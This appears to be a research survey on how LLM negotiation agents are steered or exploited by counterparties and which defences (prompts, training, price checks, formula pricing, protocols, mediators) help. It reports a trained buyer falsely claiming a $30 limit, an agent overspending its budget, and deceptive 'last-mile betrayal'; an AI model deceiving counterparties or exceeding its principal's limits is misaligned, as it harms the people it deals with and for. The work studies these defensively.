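In the calendar tasks, an agent manages one person's schedule for a day and receives a meeting request from another person's agent. It has its principal's preference for each time slot, and the other agent's preferences are the exact reverse. The other agent's first request always conflicts with the principal's calendar, but at least three slots are free for both people. In the marketplace tasks, the agent buys a product from a seller whose opening price is always above the buyer's reservation price.

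The benchmark gives two scores from 0 to 1. *Outcome optimality* is the share of the available gain that the agent won for its principal. If the seller's limit is 40 and the buyer's is 90, a buyer that pays 85 scores 0.1. *Due diligence* is how often the agent's decisions match those of a simple program that gathers information before acting, opens with a position that favors its principal, and concedes only after it has exhausted better options. This score helps separate skill from luck, since an agent that accepts the first offer without checking anything may happen to get a good one.

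Microsoft Research tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The counterparty always ran on Gemini 3 Flash, made the first proposal and negotiated for up to ten rounds. The agents completed nearly every task, but in the marketplace all four models scored at or near zero for outcome, meaning they paid close to the highest price their principals would accept. They did better in the calendar tasks, but their average outcome score was still below 0.5.

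Judging by their due diligence scores, the models failed in different ways. GPT-4.1 scored below 0.5 on both measures in 95% of marketplace tasks, so it neither prepared nor bargained properly. The other three followed a reasonable process in roughly 90% of tasks but still got a poor price. In the calendar tasks, every model scored at least 0.5 on both measures more than half the time, and Gemini 3 Flash did so in 90% of tasks.

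The simplest remedy is a *defensive prompt*, which tells the agent to consult every source it has and push for its principal's best outcome. This raised GPT-5.4's outcome score by 0.21 in the calendar tasks and 0.12 in the marketplace. GPT-4.1 barely changed, and the other two models fell in between. GPT-5.4's marketplace score started near zero, so it was still poor after the gain. With limits of 40 and 90, the gain would lower the price from about 90 to about 84.

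Microsoft Research also tested the agents against hostile counterparties, some of which followed planned strategies of pressure or probing while others used whimsical tactics. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the only model that refused hostile meeting requests with any regularity. When the other three accepted such requests, their calendar outcomes got substantially worse. In the marketplace, agents refused more often. Those that kept negotiating did about as badly as they did with ordinary sellers, because those results were already close to the worst possible.

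Defensive prompts are easy to add, but they can't cover every attack. Huang and colleagues point out that a rule such as "reject suspicious requests" protects against attacks that its author can imagine. A counterparty that generates thousands of strange stories is likely to find one that the rule doesn't seem to apply to.

The near-zero scores also depend on the setup. Hua and colleagues adapted both kinds of task in August 2026. GPT-4.1 scored 0.804 as a buyer in their version but had won almost nothing in the original, so scores from the two versions are not comparable. GPT-5.5, the newest model, did best in the adapted version. It scored 0.985 in the marketplace and 0.702 in the calendar tasks, compared with 0.727 and 0.643 for GPT-5.2.

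### Training agents to hold firm

Training can help much more than prompting. Hua and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final outcome. Its marketplace score rose from 0.174 to 0.838 and its calendar score from 0.301 to 0.540. For the marketplace, the model first had to imitate examples of good bargaining, because it almost never made a low opening offer on its own.

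The improvement carried over mainly to tasks with a similar structure, so a principal can't assume that an agent trained to haggle over prices will also defend a calendar. When Hua and colleagues combined the skills from six kinds of task in one small model, it averaged 0.627, about level with GPT-4.1 but below GPT-5.5's 0.708.

They also trained models on written reasoning in which the agent infers what the other side wants, chooses a move and predicts the reply. This worked better than training on the moves alone. Predicting the other side's next action was associated with better outcomes, but inferring its preferences was not. This fits the car sale, where agents learned the other side's preferences and still made poor offers.

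The Qwen3-30B buyer that learned to open at $10 shows how such training holds up under pressure. Its score in training was

(*B* − *P*) / |*B* − *C*|

where *B* is the buyer's budget, *C* is the seller's cost and *P* is the price. No deal scored 0, and an offer above the budget scored −1. The buyer practiced only against an ordinary seller. The researchers then tested it on new products with sellers that begged, insulted it or refused almost every offer.

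| Seller | Trained Qwen3-30B | GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.766 | 0.402 |
| Begging | 0.695 | 0.380 |
| Insulting | 0.499 | 0.126 |
| Unyielding | 0.117 | −0.001 |

The trained buyer did far better against every seller. But the researchers' explanation, that general-purpose models feel "artificial empathy" for a begging seller, doesn't fit these numbers well. Begging lowered GPT-5.4's score by only 0.022, less than it lowered the trained buyer's. Insults lowered both buyers' scores by about 0.27. Training seems to have made the model a much better bargainer overall without making it less sensitive to hostile behavior.

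A firmer buyer also loses more deals. When the seller was GPT-5.4, the trained buyer closed 75.0% of negotiations, while a GPT-5.4 buyer closed 91.4%. The trained buyer still scored higher, 0.408 to 0.182, but a principal who badly needs the item might prefer the one that closes more deals.

Another drawback is that a trained agent can be dishonest. In the sale with the $56 budget, the trained buyer falsely told the seller that it could go no higher than $30, and got the item for that price. A principal who wants a firm but honest agent would have to penalize such claims during training. For repeated dealings, training can instead teach an agent to reciprocate, as Advantage Alignment does.

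### A price floor outside the model

Even an agent that bargains well may sometimes agree to something it shouldn't. Before training, the Qwen3-30B buyer offered more than its budget in 10.35% of negotiations. Training reduced this to 0.10%, and GPT-5.4 never did it in the same test. A program that checks each offer before sending it can reduce the rate to zero for any model. The researchers used such a check to block any deal priced below the seller's cost.

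The coffee-bean market described earlier shows what such a check can and can't do. The seller values a bean at $4, the buyer has $30 and values a bean at $8, and only sales below $4 count as losses. A program that blocked those sales would cut every seller's recorded loss rate to zero. But a buyer with a clever story could still get the beans for $4.01 each, leaving the seller a gain of only one cent per bean.

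The next table shows what happens if the buyer always pushes the price down to the floor and then buys as many whole beans as it can afford.

| Floor | Beans sold | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4.01 | 7 | $0.07 | $27.93 |
| $5.00 | 6 | $6.00 | $18.00 |
| $6.00 | 5 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| $7.50 | 4 | $14.00 | $2.00 |

A higher floor protects the seller's profit but turns away some buyers who would have paid more than $4. The principal has to choose the floor based on what it knows about the market, and the program can only enforce that choice.

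The check must also cover everything that affects the value of the deal. A seller that gets $4.01 a bean but agrees to pay $1 a bean for shipping still takes a loss.

A principal can also require human approval for large or irreversible deals. This would probably have stopped the agent that spent $900 on a phone when its budget was $500. Human approval is less likely to catch a price that is slightly too high. In Anthropic's office market, people rated the weaker model's deals just as fair as the stronger model's.

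### Letting code set the price

A stricter approach is to prevent the language model from setting prices at all. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (Nguyen, Wang and Bras, 2026) describes a system for freight brokers, who hire trucking companies (carriers) to move goods. A formula calculates every offer, and a language model, if the broker uses one, only puts the offer into words.

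The broker's pricing software supplies a minimum rate, a target and a maximum. In round *t* of *T*, the formula offers

minimum + (*t*/*T*)^(1/β) × (target − minimum)

The number β sets how fast the broker concedes. It equals 3 divided by the gap between target and minimum, measured as a percentage of the minimum. With a minimum of $2,000 and ten rounds, the offers in round five look like this:

| Target | Gap | β | Offer in round five | Share of the gap conceded |
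|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,020 | 1% | 3 | $2,016 | 79% |
| $2,060 | 3% | 1 | $2,030 | 50% |
| $2,150 | 7.5% | 0.4 | $2,027 | 18% |

When there is little to save, the broker concedes quickly to secure a truck. When there is a lot to save, it holds out.

Freight prices can change during a negotiation, and a new target could make the formula produce a lower offer than the last one, which carriers would see as bad faith. If the last offer is above the new target, the system repeats it. Otherwise, it finds the point on the new curve that matches the last offer and continues from there. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the broker's offers never go down under these rules.

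The study included 115,125 simulated negotiations. One part tested the formula and an unrestricted language model, GPT-OSS 20B, against the same five kinds of scripted carrier. Savings are the share of the range between the maximum and minimum that the broker kept in completed deals.

| | Formula | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 64.4% | 69.6% |
| Savings | 0.690 | 0.642 |
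| Offers withdrawn per negotiation | 0 | 2.64 |
| Deals with carriers that barely move | 4.4% | 32.9% |

The difference in the overall deal rate could be due to chance, but the difference in savings is too large for that. When failed negotiations are counted as zero, though, the two brokers saved almost the same, about 0.44 and 0.45. GPT-OSS 20B closed more deals with stubborn carriers than the formula did, perhaps because it was prompted to concede faster near the deadline.

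The formula doesn't take the carrier's messages as input, so begging, fake treaties and prompt injection can't change its offers. However, none of the experiments included such attacks, and an attacker could instead target whatever component extracts the carrier's price from its message.

A carrier can also steer the broker without words, because the broker's offers depend only on the round and the target. The carrier's best response to such predictable offers is to wait. Carriers that barely moved until after round seven left the broker with savings of 0.666, compared with 0.813 for cooperative ones. But the broker knows in advance the most it can lose, because waiting can't get a carrier more than the target set by the pricing software.

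The tests used invented shipments and a small model, and two of the three researchers work for a freight company. A stronger model might beat the formula, but it would cost more to run and be harder to audit.

### Checking messages against a protocol

A market's rules can also protect agents. Albayaydh and Zhao propose that agents send binding offers in a fixed format, separate from ordinary conversation. A program between the two agents checks each message before delivering it. It returns messages that break a rule, such as an offer made after the deadline, and flags offers that are worse for the sender than its previous one.

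The researchers tested this with two Llama models on the task in which two agents divide goods A and B. An even split of both goods achieves 75% of the best possible combined value. The table shows the share of negotiations that ended in agreement and the average share of the best possible combined value that those agreements achieved.

| Model | Free text | Fixed format | Fixed format with checks |
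|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.0%, 75.3% | 100%, 75.8% | 100%, 78.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 93.3%, 76.1% | 100%, 83.5% | 100%, 82.8% |

Part of the improvement in agreement is an artifact of the scoring. Albayaydh and Zhao read the three conversations that Llama 3.1 8B had supposedly failed and found that in two of them the agents had agreed, but in words the scoring program didn't recognize. The checks reduced the standard deviation of the results from 0.152 to 0.083 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.066 to 0.058 for Llama 4 Scout, but had little effect on how good the deals were. Each figure comes from only 30 negotiations.

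A protocol can make sure that an offer is valid, but not that it is wise. One proposed rule comes close by requiring an agent to give a reason before it worsens its own offer twice in a row. This rule would apply to the halfway seller as soon as the buyer held firm, but it would also apply to any honest seller making ordinary concessions, and a language model can easily make up a reason.

Some market rules make it pointless to model the other participants. In a sealed-bid, second-price auction, each bidder submits one secret bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose an item is worth 90 to one bidder and the best rival bid is 65. Bidding 90 wins the item for 65. A lower bid wouldn't reduce the price but could lose the item. A higher bid would change the result only if a rival bid more than 90, and the bidder would then pay more than the item is worth to it.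 The bidder therefore does best by bidding 90, whatever it believes about the other bids.

Language models don't always follow this logic. Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 in all 30 auctions, while Llama 3.1 8B did so only once and otherwise bid between 75 and 100. The right bidder won every time, so checking only the winners would have missed the problem. In a harder task, three agents had to divide five jobs, and only one of 24 attempts succeeded.

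### A mediator that hears both sides

A neutral mediator could talk to each side in private and find trades that the two sides miss because they keep information from each other. Yang and Nyarko (2026) tested this idea in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* with 344 people who negotiated in pairs over the sale of a web domain. For half of the pairs, after the two people had agreed on a deal, GPT-4.1 interviewed each of them confidentially and proposed a revised contract, which replaced the original only if both accepted it.

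A buyer who urgently needs the domain has to hide this until the price is settled, or the seller could charge more. Afterward the buyer can safely reveal it, since neither side can change the deal alone.

Both people accepted the proposal in 65 of 75 pairs (86.7%). People with the mediator rated their satisfaction with the final deal at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 for those without it. The proposals left the price unchanged in 73 of the 75 pairs. They added terms that people had rarely thought of, such as when to pay and who handles the transfer.

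Yang and Nyarko note that some of the extra satisfaction may come from the interview itself, because the other pairs had nothing comparable. The study also measured opinions, not the value of the deals. The method is limited as a defense against steering because a buyer who has already agreed to a bad price keeps that price, since the seller would reject any proposal that lowered it. The mediator also has to be trustworthy, since it learns the secrets of both sides. All the negotiators were people, so it is unclear how well the method would work for agents.

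### Proposals without test results

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call steering "policy exploitation" when an agent finds a flaw in its counterparty and builds a strategy around it. They consider it most likely when one agent is more capable or better informed than the other. They list several controls for this and other forms of unfair bargaining but don't test them.

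| Proposal | How it would help | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval | A person can stop a large or irreversible deal | It slows the agent down, and people may miss small losses |
| Standards of conduct | Developers know which tactics the market forbids | Someone has to detect violations |
| Cancellation periods and arbitration | The losing side can undo an exploitative deal | They work only at human speed |
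| Commitment devices, such as contracts that a program carries out automatically | An agent can make promises that others can rely on | A bad commitment is just as binding |
| Reputation records | Agents can avoid counterparties with a bad history | A cheater can return under a new name |
| Proofs that reveal only one fact | A buyer can prove that it has enough money without showing its balance | Both sides need a shared system for checking proofs |

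An organization can introduce human approval on its own, but the other proposals need shared infrastructure or an agreement among all the organizations in a market. These proposals are harder to put in place on the open internet, where no one governs all the agents.

Reputation depends on being able to identify agents reliably. The A2A protocol supports signed profiles, which make it harder for one agent to impersonate another, but a signature doesn't stop an owner from abandoning a bad record and registering a new agent. A market could discourage this by charging a deposit or by limiting newcomers to small deals.

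A good record can also mislead. Reid and colleagues describe "last-mile betrayal", in which an agent builds trust over time and cheats when the stakes are highest. Suppose a seller makes an honest profit of $2 on each of 50 small sales, then takes $5,000 for an order it never delivers. The 50 good ratings were real, but the seller had little to gain from cheating on those sales. A useful record would show the size of past deals as well as how they ended.

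A public history of offers creates another problem for an agent that wants to be hard to model, because a stranger could learn its concession rule before the first message. But an agent that refuses to give in to threats benefits when others know that it refuses. A market could serve both purposes by publishing whether an agent kept its agreements, but not the offers that led to them.
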